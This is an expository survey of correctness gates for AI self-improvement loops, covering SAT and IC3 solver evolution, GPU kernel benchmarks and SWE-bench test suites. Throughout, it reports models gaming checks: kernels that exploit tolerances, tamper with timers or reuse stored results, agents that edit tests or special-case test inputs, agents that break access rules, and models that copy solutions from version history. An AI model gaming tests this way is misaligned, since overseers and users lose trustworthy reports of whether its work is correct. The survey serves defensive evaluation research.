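The agents also worked under a fixed set of written rules. In a preliminary run of 20 cycles without them, seven cycles failed and eight produced much slower solvers, so at most five were useful. In runs without the rules, agents tried to stop the search early by predicting that a formula was satisfiable, and some edits accidentally weakened the proof output. With the rules, failures, crashes and slowdowns affected at most 24 of 70 cycles, but the rules may not account for the whole difference because the 20-cycle run came from an earlier stage of the project. The rules mainly improve the proposer by lowering the share of wrong candidates. The certificate check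 would reject a guessed answer even without a rule against guessing.

One of the rules forbids code tailored to particular formulas, which a certificate check cannot detect. A solver could store assignments for the satisfiable formulas in the 2024 set and print them almost instantly. Every certificate would be valid and the score would be high, but the solver would be no better on new formulas.

Yu and colleagues withheld PAR-2, the competition's score, until after cycle 33 out of a similar worry that the agents would tune the solver to it. In the early cycles, the main feedback was the number of formulas solved, and the solvers improved mostly on unsatisfiable formulas. After PAR-2 and counts at several time limits became visible, the agents concentrated on solving medium and hard satisfiable formulas faster, which lowers PAR-2 more. The correctness requirement was the same in both periods,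 so the feedback determined which of the many correct solvers the loop moved towards. No comparison run had PAR-2 visible from the start, so the benefit of hiding it remains unclear.

Many of the changes that lasted made the solver adjust itself while running. SAT solvers spend some of their time shortening clauses. Doing this aggressively speeds up proofs of unsatisfiability but slows the search for satisfying assignments. For example, the agents added a controller that tracks how much each check shortens a clause and adjusts the effort to match.

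The final test used the formulas of the 2025 competition, which the loop had not used. With a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, the three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of them, while the competition's top two entrants solved 334 and 331. All these figures come from Yu and colleagues' own runs. The two entrants' official counts, on different hardware, were 327 and 321. Because the formulas were new, memorised answers cannot explain the results, but if Yu and colleagues chose their three solvers by the 2025 results, the comparison slightly overstates those solvers' advantage. Independent confirmation is also difficult. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* compares its solvers with several others written with language models, but leaves out SATLUTION, which it describes as closed-source.

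When SATLUTION ran fully automatically, its agents often got stuck on wrong answers and memory errors, and people had to step in. In the later stages people also directed the overall strategy and left the programming to the agents. This help made up for weaknesses in the proposer. Nobody had to read a new version to decide whether its answers were right, because they could be checked using the certificates. The language models cost $1,938, and Yu and colleagues estimate that the computing for evaluation cost $9,000 to $13,500.

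### How IC3-Evolve edits a circuit checker

Miao and colleagues (2026) built a similar loop, IC3-Evolve, for the algorithm that checks circuits with memory. IC3 constructs a series of formulas, one for each number of steps, until two neighbours match and form an inductive invariant. Four activities take up most of its running time, and each became a *slot*, a named part of the program that an agent may edit:

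- **Ordering the work.** IC3 keeps a list of states that lead to a violation, and has to show that the circuit cannot reach them. It can take them in any order.
- **Working backwards.** If some earlier state leads to one on the list, IC3 adds the earlier state too. It tries to describe that state loosely enough to cover many similar ones.
- **Ruling out states.** If no earlier state leads to a listed one, IC3 adds a clause that excludes it, then tries to shorten the clause so that it excludes more states.
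- **Pushing clauses forward.** IC3 tests whether each clause also holds one step later, and if so copies it into the next formula.

The earlier three-bit counter, which adds 2 at each tick and must never reach 5, shows why shortening a clause matters. The next state after 3 is 5, so IC3 has to exclude 3 as well. In binary, 3 is 011, and the full three-bit clause excludes only that state. Dropping the first two bits from the clause leaves "the last bit is 0", which excludes every odd number and is the invariant that proves the property. Each attempt to drop a bit requires a SAT query, so IC3 needs a rule for when to stop trying.

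Such rules affect only speed, as long as IC3 still runs the SAT query behind every clause and stops only when two formulas match. An agent that edits the surrounding code can accidentally break either condition, so the loop rejects any candidate with a missing or invalid certificate. The simulator AIGSIM replays each reported violation, and a separate program, CERTIFAIGER, checks each invariant.

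The agents' instructions limit an edit to 80 added lines in three files and put the bundled SAT solver, the circuit-format library and the tests off limits. This is stricter than self-evolved ABC, where one agent worked in the directory that contained the checker. One remaining weakness is that a second language-model agent runs the checks and is prompted to read the results and choose whether to accept, revert or retry. A short script could enforce the certificate rule without relying on a model to read a log correctly.

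The loop began with IC3ref, a textbook version of the algorithm, and ran for 200 rounds on 100 public problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. Edits with small gains sometimes mattered later. The first accepted edit to clause pushing lowered PAR-2 from 1,050.61 to 1,050.42 seconds, a difference that could easily be timing noise, but it also made the program record how often pushing succeeded. Two later edits used similar records to spend less time on formulas where pushing kept failing, and PAR-2 fell to 943.07 seconds. With a promotion margin of even 1%, the loop would have rejected the first edit.

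### The edit that seemed to solve nine more problems

In rounds 93 and 94, an agent proposed a new rule for cleaning up clauses. The edited checker appeared to solve nine more of the 100 problems, and a loop that selected on performance alone would have promoted it. But its answers failed the independent checks, so the gate rejected it.

A gain of nine problems is very large here, since the whole run of 200 rounds ended only 17 ahead of the seed. Miao and colleagues do not describe the bug, but clause cleaning could produce one in the following way. Suppose two successive formulas differ only in one clause, which IC3 could not push from the first into the second. If the cleaning routine deletes this clause, the formulas match, and IC3 reports that the property holds. But the remaining clauses may have depended on the deleted one, in which case some step of the circuit breaks the supposed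 invariant. CERTIFAIGER can find such a step with a SAT query. Without that query, the bug would turn timeouts into quick answers of "safe", the change that lowers PAR-2 most.

Checking invariants was a stronger defence than comparing answers with known results would have been, because an invariant check tests whether the checker has established its answer. The problems that a checker solves for the first time are the most likely to have no recorded answer. A "safe" answer is also often true even when the checker has not justified it. Of the 75 problems that the seed solved, 54 were safe, so a checker that reported "safe" too readily could agree with the records most of the time.

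This is a single incident, and Miao and colleagues do not report how many other edits failed for the same reason. They also do not say whether the nine new answers were false or only had faulty certificates. Either way, without the gate, the loop would have adopted a checker whose answers could not be trusted and built on it for more than a hundred further rounds.

With the gate in place, the final version solved more problems on all three test sets:

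| Problem set | Seed | Seed with a newer SAT solver | Evolved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 public problems used by the loop | 75 | 85 | 92 |
| 100 unseen public problems | 75 | 85 | 94 |
| 302 unseen industrial problems | 187 | 198 | 225 |

The middle column is the fairer baseline because the evolved version uses CaDiCaL, a newer SAT solver, which by itself lets the unmodified seed solve 10 or 11 more problems on each set. Beyond that, the evolved version solves 7, 9 and 27 more. These gains are at least as large on unseen problems as on those the loop used, so there is little sign of overfitting. The evolved version also beat rIC3, a winner of the hardware model-checking competition in 2024 and 2025, which solved 86, 89 and 182 problems when run with CaDiCaL.

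### Soundness does not guarantee coverage

The gate checks only the answers a candidate gives. If a candidate runs out of time, there is no certificate to check, so a candidate that never answered anything would pass. Only the score discourages leaving problems unanswered, and in an average score, gains on some problems can mask losses on others.

On the industrial problems, the seed found 39 violations and proved 148 circuits safe, while the evolved version found 36 violations and proved 189 circuits safe. The evolved version therefore solves 20% more problems in total but is slightly worse at finding bugs. It may have missed more than three of the seed's violations and found some others instead. Changing the SAT solver explains part of the drop, since the seed with CaDiCaL found 38 violations.

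Results on the loop's own problems did not indicate that the evolved version would miss these circuits. The number of violations found there rose from 21 to 24, and on the unseen public set it rose from 26 to 28. The gate did not fail either, because the evolved version did not call any of the missed circuits safe. It timed out on them, so a user would at least know that the question was still open.

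A builder who cares about coverage has to make it a separate requirement. One option is to set separate minimums for violations found and proofs completed, so that gains in one cannot make up for losses in the other. A stricter option is to require a candidate to solve every problem the seed solved comfortably within the time limit. Problems near the limit need some allowance, because a small change in timing can push them over it. Users can also run the old and new versions in parallel and take the first certified answer. This doubles the computing but loses none of the problems the seed could solve.

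### Checking every answer after the loop ends

Certificates also protect users on problems that the loop never tried, if users keep checking the certificates. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* relies entirely on this protection. Coding agents wrote SAT solvers from scratch for 189 families of formulas, such as those from one kind of puzzle or circuit, at an average cost of $37 each. The researchers used a formally verified checker to examine the solvers' answers rather than trying to establish that any solver was correct in general.

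When these solvers ran on formulas from other families, the checking programs rejected results from seven pairings of solver and family. Six were false alarms caused by a bug in a program that prepares proofs for the verified checker. The seventh was a real error. A solver for routing problems read its input in 64-kilobyte blocks and could lose a minus sign at the edge of a block, so it solved a different formula from the one it had received. The bug appears only when a single clause takes up more than 64 kilobytes of text and a minus sign falls on the boundary. A gate that ran the solver on a few hundred ordinary formulas would probably have missed the bug, but checking every answer caught the error when it occurred.

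The specialised solvers are also sound, but have even narrower coverage. Most quickly return "unknown" on unfamiliar kinds of formula, as their instructions required. For a few families, even the solvers specialised for that family did poorly. On agile, a family of circuit formulas, the best of three specialised solvers solved 341 of 520 held-out formulas, while the baseline, chosen from recent competition winners, solved 499.

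A solver's score has to include the time taken to check its proofs. Averaged over the families, the specialised solvers improved PAR-2 twelvefold over the best of four competition winners, but only fivefold when checking time was counted for both sides. In one family, a solver with a 917-fold improvement scored more than three times worse than the baseline once checking was included, because its proofs were quick to write but very slow to check. The agents' instructions asked them to keep proofs quick to check and set a time limit for checking, but the score left checking time out. In a trial on circuit equivalence, a specialised solver was 2.16 times as fast as ABC's built-in checker on one set of designs, but slower than ABC when the solver's proofs had to be checked. ABC produced no proofs in that comparison.

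Parallel solvers face the same trade-off. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) describes a research group's entries in that year's SAT Competition. A version that checked proofs while it ran performed much worse than the group's main entry. That version also used a different underlying solver, so checking may explain only part of the gap.

Certificates cannot show where an answer came from, because a borrowed solver's proofs are as valid as any others. Finding rule violations therefore required inspecting the code and the agents' logs. An audit of the 567 runs that produced the specialised solvers found seven in which an agent had broken the rules on internet access or on bundling existing solvers. The researchers repeated those runs before reporting results.

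Some good candidates cannot pass a certificate gate because writing the proof is harder than finding the answer. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an SMT solver written entirely by a coding agent. The solver supports one theory, on which it solved nearly as many benchmark problems as established solvers. Generating proofs that Lean accepts was the hardest part. It needed considerable human guidance and still fails on some problems. Some other solving techniques have no supported proof format yet, so a loop with a strict certificate gate would reject solvers that use them even if all their answers were right. The SAT Competition puts such solvers in a separate Experimental Track, where they can win an award only by outperforming one of the top three solvers in the Main Track.

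## Optimising GPU kernels under numerical tests

A GPU kernel is a small program that a graphics processor runs on many pieces of data at once. Neural networks consist largely of kernels that multiply matrices, sum long lists of numbers or apply one function to every entry of an array. Most developers call ready-made kernels through a library such as PyTorch. A custom kernel can be faster because it combines several operations in one pass over the data. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GELU, a function common in neural networks. PyTorch computed it with seven kernels, each of which read its input from memory and wrote its result back. GPT-5.5 wrote a single kernel that did all seven steps in one pass and ran 8.5 times as fast.

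Kernels suit a self-improvement loop because the PyTorch version can serve as the reference and running time as the score. But a kernel doesn't produce a certificate that its output is correct, and the gate usually can't require that output to match the reference exactly.

### Why the gate needs a tolerance

Computers round the result of each floating-point operation, so the order of the operations matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding a second 1 changes nothing either, but adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 16,777,218. A GPU sums a long list by dividing it among many threads, so a correct kernel may group the additions differently from PyTorch, and a gate that required identical results could reject it.

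The usual gate runs both versions on the same random inputs and accepts small differences. *KernelBench*, the standard benchmark in this field, has 250 tasks in three levels: single operations, chains of operations and whole neural networks. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, show that it requires, for every output,

|candidate − reference| ≤ t + t × |output|,

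where t is 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. If a kernel passes, the benchmark times it over several runs. Its speed-up is the reference's running time divided by its own.

A small t makes the gate less complete. Zhang and colleagues estimate that adding a million numbers in a different order changes the result by about 0.00012, and that a chain of such operations can change it by 0.0006, so they set t to 0.001 for 32-bit numbers. When t was tightened to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks on which Claude Opus 4.7 had a passing kernel fell from 95% to 71%. GPT-5.5's average speed-up on these tasks rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because the tasks that the stricter test removed from the average were mostly ones with long sums, on which its kernels were slow.

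Whatever the tolerance, each candidate has to stay within it of the original reference, because small errors can accumulate over many promotions.

### How a kernel that returns zeros can pass

The first t in the formula is an absolute tolerance, which allows an error of up to that size however small the correct output is. With an absolute tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes if every correct output is smaller than 0.01 in magnitude.

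An output of all zeros can pass the test for softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. KernelBench's softmax task has rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average share is about 0.0000025, or 1/4,000 of the tolerance for 16-bit numbers. Agarwal and colleagues examined 60 single-operation tasks and found that all-zero outputs would pass four of them with 16-bit numbers and two with 32-bit numbers.

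Two incorrect kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own results passed because of this weakness. One applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers. Each block added up to 1, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. The outputs were hundreds of times too large, but at roughly 0.001 they were still well below the tolerance. This kernel scored a speed-up of 1.741, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a speed-up of 283. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible. The task requires reading 1.6 billion two-byte numbers and writing as many, or 6.4 gigabytes in total, which takes about 4 milliseconds at the 1.5 terabytes per second that their GPU can achieve.

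Agarwal and colleagues, who published these cases in September 2026, stress that no training or search had rewarded the models for speed. A loop would have promoted the 283-fold kernel and then rejected every correct kernel as too slow.

They propose measuring errors relative to the output. The square root of the sum of squared errors must be less than 2% of the same measure of the reference output, and the largest single error must be less than 5% of the largest output. Returning zeros gives a relative error of 100% at any scale. They also propose measuring how much of the output the kernel wrote, and testing known properties, such as whether softmax rows add up to 1. The check on the amount written would have missed the block-by-block kernel, which filled its whole output, although they write that any one of these checks would have caught both kernels.

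Relative limits can still miss errors in small outputs when other outputs are large. Suppose the correct outputs are 100, 1, 1 and 1, and a kernel returns 100, 0, 0 and 0. The total relative error is 1.7% and the largest error is 1% of the largest output, so the kernel passes both limits. Judging each output by its own relative error would catch this, but it would also reject correct kernels when the true answer is close to zero. Agarwal and colleagues had a similar problem when an early version of their check divided by numbers as small as 10^-12 and made three correct kernels look wrong by a factor of 10^11.

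Some work still uses purely absolute error limits. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 with a gate that accepts a kernel if every output differs from the correct value by less than 0.001. On any task whose correct outputs are all smaller than 0.001 in magnitude, this numerical check would accept a kernel that returns only zeros.

### Early cases from 2025

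Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer was an early system that used evolutionary search to find faster kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) report in *Kevin* that it cost about $15 per kernel. Its developers later proposed robust-kbench, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a hardened test that adds checks by a language model.

Baronio and colleagues trained a model called Kevin by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that receive high rewards. An incorrect kernel received 0, and a correct one received 0.3 plus its speed-up. In early experiments, a smaller model copied the PyTorch version, or wrote a broken kernel with instructions to fall back on PyTorch if it failed. A copy received about 1.3, while a genuine attempt that failed received nothing, so training reinforced copying. Copying does little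 harm in a correctness-gated loop, which doesn't promote a kernel that is correct but no faster. Baronio and colleagues then gave zero reward to any program that contained PyTorch's standard operations or Python's error-handling commands, though simple rules like these can also reject legitimate programs.

They also found a bug in KernelBench's testing code. The reference ran just before the candidate, whose output could occupy memory that still held the reference's answers. A kernel that computed only part of the output could therefore pass. Running the candidate first fixed the bug. They also enlarged small inputs, because the time needed to start a kernel dominated the measurement. For softmax, though, longer rows mean smaller outputs, so enlarging the inputs can weaken the correctness check while improving the timing.

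*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a different problem with reinforcement learning. A GPU can work through several queues of tasks, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. In an initial version, 82 of the 250 kernels moved work to other streams, which produced an apparent 18-fold overall speed-up although the computation was no faster. Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for all streams and added a model that inspects any kernel whose reward jumps, using a database of known exploits.

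These problems led to changes in the benchmarks. According to Zhang and colleagues, KernelBench's developers released version 0.1 with larger tasks, random inputs from several distributions and a fix for a model that carried information over between runs. In newer benchmarks, the software that runs the tests also includes defences against exploits.

### Reduced precision, false timings and stored results

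Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark at Nvidia with 235 tasks from 124 AI models. When they ran agents on these tasks, their checks flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The failures fall into three groups:

- **Reduced precision.** In 259 submissions, the kernel calculated with fewer digits than the task called for and converted the result back to the required format.
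- **Interference with timing.** 134 submissions replaced the functions that measure time, and 100 moved work to streams that the timer did not cover.
- **Reuse of stored results.** 67 submissions kept the answer from the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs.

The remaining submissions were rarer variants of the last two groups.

Reduced precision is the hardest of these to judge, because the answer may still be accurate enough. Lin and colleagues allow it when the outputs meet tight tolerances and have the right format. For most tasks, they set the tolerance by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the absolute tolerance those runs require. The specification should state which precision a task needs, since otherwise the chosen tolerance determines which precisions are acceptable.

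Better isolation helps with the other two groups. Before every timed run, the benchmark clears the GPU's cache and copies the inputs to new memory addresses, which makes it harder for a kernel to recognise a case it has already solved. It also fixes the GPU's clock speed and bans extra streams, which also rules out some legitimate designs. Each submission runs in its own process so that it cannot affect later ones. It may still be able to alter the timing functions within that process, so the benchmark checks that they are unchanged.

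The block-by-block softmax kernel would pass all these timing checks because it really is fast, even though its result is wrong. Lin and colleagues also calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each task, based on the number of operations and the amount of data to move, and flag any faster result for investigation. This would catch a kernel that writes almost nothing, but not the block-by-block kernel, which moves as much data as a correct one. A legitimate shortcut can also beat the limit, because the limit depends only on the size of the data, not its values.

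The checks flagged 589 submissions, but that count does not include any exploits they missed. Lin and colleagues still require a person to review any solution before it becomes a new baseline for scoring. In a self-improvement loop, a person would have to approve each new baseline, which is much less work than reviewing every candidate.

### How far the claimed speed-ups fell

Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford published KernelBench-Verified in July 2026. They had seven language models write five kernels for each KernelBench task and kept the fastest correct one. They then made two corrections to the evaluation.

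The first was a fairer baseline. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply 32-bit matrices much faster if they first round the inputs to a shorter format, TF32. KernelBench left the PyTorch setting for this off, so a kernel could appear fast merely by using TF32. Zhang and colleagues turned the setting on for the baseline. Because TF32 reduces precision, the baseline and the candidates have to follow the same rule on using it.

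The second was to test each kernel on four versions of the inputs: the originals, the originals multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and the originals with their signs reversed. KernelBench usually draws its inputs from between 0 and 1. One task is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and therefore leaves these inputs unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input untouched if it had the size used in the test, and otherwise ran a correct kernel. It scored a speed-up of 374. Reversing the signs exposes this shortcut, but changing the input's size would not. Nor would the 1,000 random inputs that Li and colleagues used per kernel, instead of the usual five, if they all came from the same range.

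The new inputs also revealed ordinary mistakes. One kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is algebraically correct, but when the two terms are nearly equal, subtracting them can leave mostly rounding error. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs and reached 0.236 on the inputs multiplied by 3.

With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. No model averaged above 1 at any level. For chains of operations, the new baseline lowered the speed-up from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only to 0.85. For single operations, the hidden tests alone lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then lowered it to 0.90.

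A loop would do better than these averages. GPT-5.5 beat the corrected baseline on 53% of tasks, and a loop would keep the PyTorch version on the rest. It could also give the model feedback and let it try again. When Zhang and colleagues used 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on chains of operations.

However, a faster kernel may barely speed up the whole application. Agarwal and colleagues found that language models spend 80–86% of their inference time in matrix and attention kernels that are already highly optimised. They estimate a realistic overall gain of roughly 1% for these models, compared with 8.6% for a recommendation system.

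### What reading the code can find

Static analysis examines a program without running it. KernelBench's anti-cheating check looks for calls to existing libraries, and it missed both faulty softmax kernels because they made none. Tehrani and colleagues check whether the main program refers, directly or through other functions, to a custom kernel. This catches a kernel that the program never mentions, but not one called only in a branch that never runs, or one that only adds zero to its input. The team therefore follows this check with a GPT-5 judge that looks for known tricks.

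Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 audit the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both corrections. Each model independently compared every kernel's code with the reference. Both models had also taken part in the benchmark, so they were judging some of their own kernels.

| Flagged by | Kernels | Zhang and colleagues' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 6 | Four genuine exploits, two legitimate kernels |
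| Claude Sonnet 4.6 only | 8 | Incorrect algebra, but within tolerance on the tests |
| GPT-5.5 only | 34 | Mostly differences on unusual inputs, such as invalid numbers |
| Neither | 405 | No problem flagged |

The four exploits make up 0.9% of the kernels. The eight kernels with incorrect algebra are also wrong, so at least 2.6% are faulty. A gate that rejected a kernel only when both judges objected would accept those eight. Rejecting a kernel when either judge objected would remove 48, including the two legitimate ones. Zhang and colleagues report manually reviewing only the six kernels that both judges flagged, so the audit can't show how many faults both judges missed.

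One of the four exploits shows a limit of testing with varied inputs. The task was to multiply each entry of a large table by its column's number, process the results and average them. The kernel used the row's number instead. With more than a billion random entries, its average was almost the same as the correct one on all four versions of the inputs. An input with very large values in a single column would have exposed the mistake.

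Another case suggests that the judges can agree for different reasons. The task was to calculate running products, and the kernel stopped multiplying once a product reached exactly zero, leaving the remaining outputs at zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 objected that the kernel would fail on inputs of 1 or more. It actually handles finite inputs of that size correctly, because it stops only at zero, and zero times any finite number is zero. GPT-5.5 correctly objected that an infinity or an invalid number later in the row should change the result. The manual review counted this kernel as a genuine exploit, although a specification limited to finite numbers would allow it.

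When Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and exact sizes from the models' instructions for the four exploits, the new kernels no longer used the shortcuts. But withholding the sizes can also prevent legitimate optimisation. Both of the legitimate kernels had fixed loop lengths to match the task, a standard technique that lets the compiler produce faster code, and one ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. If a kernel will only run at one size, there is no reason for the gate to reject it for failing at others.

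Tests and judges cannot fix a badly designed task. In three KernelBench tasks, the operations cancel out, so the correct answer is always zero. GPT-5.5 used this to write kernels that return zeros, with speed-ups of up to 235 times. Those kernels were correct, so Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks from the benchmark.

### What a proof of equivalence would need to cover

A proof could cover every input, including the patterned ones that random tests miss, but it first needs a definition of equivalence. If the definition requires identical floating-point results, the gate will reject correct kernels that add numbers in a different order. If the definition treats numbers as exact, the gate will accept those kernels, but it will also accept the faulty variance calculation, because the two formulas are algebraically equal. A complete proof would have to show that the formulas agree and bound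 the rounding error for a stated range of inputs. A loop could instead use a proof about exact numbers to rule out mistakes such as using the wrong row or skipping negative inputs, and numerical tests to check for unstable arithmetic.

Some kernels copy or rearrange data without doing arithmetic on it, so the gate can require exact equality instead of allowing a tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues' fastest kernel for recommendation systems was of this kind. It combined eight table lookups into one step, ran 6.9 times as fast as the baseline and matched the reference bit for bit.

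## Changing whole software projects under a test suite

A GPU kernel computes one function and can be checked against its PyTorch version on any input, but a large software project has thousands of behaviours, and often the only executable record of them is its *test suite*. This is a collection of small programs that each run part of the project and compare the output with an expected result. Coding agents now change such projects thousands of lines at a time, and the usual condition for accepting their changes is that the test suite passes.

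### What a passing suite establishes

Passing the test suite shows that the project gave the expected results for the tested inputs, on that run and that machine. It does not guarantee correct results for other inputs, or anything about properties the tests do not check, such as memory use.

The Python function below saves a file in a folder, represented here by a table of file names and contents. It should refuse to replace an existing file unless the caller allows it.

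```
def save(folder, name, data, overwrite=False):
    taken = [n.lower() for n in folder]
    if name.lower() in taken and not overwrite:
        raise FileExistsError(name)
    folder[name] = data
```

A user reports that the function won't save "Report.txt" in a folder that holds "report.txt", although these are different files. The developers add a test for this case to the two they already have. An agent then deletes the first three lines of the function's body, which contain the name check. A correct fix would keep the check but compare the names exactly.

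| Case | Original | Check deleted | Correct fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: save a.txt in an empty folder | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Test 2: replace a.txt with permission | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Test 3: save Report.txt beside report.txt | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Untested: replace a.txt without permission | Refuses | Destroys the old file | Refuses |

Both fixes pass the test suite, but one of them destroys users' files. That fix is also shorter and faster, so a loop that scored code on length or speed would select it.

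### Plausible patches and correct patches

Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem before language models wrote code. The repair tools GenProg, RSRepair and AE tried small edits to a faulty program until every test passed. The field uses the term *patch overfitting* for edits that fit the tests but not the intended behaviour. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) calls a patch that passes all the tests "plausible", and cites a 2015 study by Qi and colleagues showing that the overwhelming majority of the three tools' plausible patches were wrong.

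*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) reports Qi and colleagues' finding that most of the plausible patches, including all the correct ones, amounted to a single deletion of functionality, like the agent's change to the save function. Qi's team then built Kali, a repair program that can only delete, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the three more elaborate systems. Deletion tends to pass a weak test suite because removing a feature fails a test only if someone wrote a test for that feature.

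The same review describes an evaluation of GenProg and RSRepair on 998 bugs, in which overfitted patches often broke functionality that had few tests. Suites that exercised more of the code led to better patches. A stronger suite therefore helps the search find better patches as well as helping the gate reject bad ones.

### What the SWE-bench audits found

SWE-bench Verified, published by OpenAI in August 2024, became a standard benchmark for coding agents and uses ordinary project tests as its gate. Each of its 500 problems comes from an open-source Python project and pairs a bug report or feature request with the change that resolved it. The agent's change is checked with two groups of tests that the agent doesn't see. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after the change. The second passes on the old code and should still pass afterward, which shows whether the change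 broke anything that already worked.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a working solution that gives its function another name fails before any test can run. In 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description didn't ask for. For example, one problem describes a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

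Tests of both kinds reject correct code, which makes the gate less complete. The audit could find them because it started from problems that models often failed. It was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong code, since models pass those problems easily. The 59.4% also applies only to the audited problems, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

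OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice after a second audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and engineers judged 249 broken. This audit did look for unsound gates, where tests check too little of the requested feature and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review put it at 4.1%.

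The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Weak tests explain some of these passes. Memorization may explain others, because a model trained on the original change can supply a name that the description leaves out. In the earlier audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. On one of them, its reasoning included the fact that a later version of the project had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required.

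### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

A more direct way to measure wrong acceptances is to have a project's maintainers review the accepted patches. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches written by five models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether it came from a person or a model.

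The maintainers' decisions were noisy. They accepted only about 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Minor objections do not explain the gap, because when METR counted every patch that reviewers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

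The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they did not fix the problem, broke other code, or fell short of the project's style standards. Since poor style is not an error, the rejection rate overstates how often the suite accepted wrong behaviour. Style should still count in a loop that runs for months, because each new candidate builds on the code of earlier ones. The models in the study also had only one attempt and no feedback from reviewers, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

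METR also asked maintainers about 31 patches, covering 27 problems, that had failed the tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those problems. OpenAI's much higher figure does not contradict this, because OpenAI looked only at the problems that models most often failed. It also asked whether the tests could reject any correct solution, whereas METR asked whether the particular patches that failed were good.

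### Agents that exploit the tests

The patches described so far were mostly honest attempts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models pass tests in ways that break the specification. The researchers took coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the description. In one version, they altered a single expected value, so a test might require f(2) to equal 5 when the description implies 4. In the other, they kept the original test and added a contradictory one. They told the agents to follow the description and not to edit the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

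GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks with one altered test value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short single-function problems with one altered test value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test input and returned the required value. A few returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything, or counted the tests' calls to a function and changed its answer on the second call. The last method can pass both halves of a contradiction.

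These results mean that false rejections do more harm to a self-improvement loop than wasting a few candidates. If one test in the suite is wrong, every correct candidate fails. The share of correct candidates that the gate accepts, α, falls to zero, so any candidate that passes is wrong, even if the gate rejects nearly all wrong candidates. The loop will keep running new attempts until one passes. In the experiment, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the normal SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

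Zhong and colleagues tested several defences:

- Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the normal tasks.
- Making the tests read-only restored normal performance and stopped agents from editing them. It did not stop code that recognises particular inputs.
- Letting an agent report a faulty task and stop cut GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
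- Telling agents to stop and explain when a test is flawed cut GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory short problems from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench, a similarly strict prompt only lowered it from 66% to 54%.

Besides keeping the visible tests read-only and hiding the rest, a loop can therefore accept a report of a faulty test as a valid end to a turn. A person then has to decide whether the test is wrong.

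The agent's workspace can also contain the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding models copying solutions from the projects' version history.

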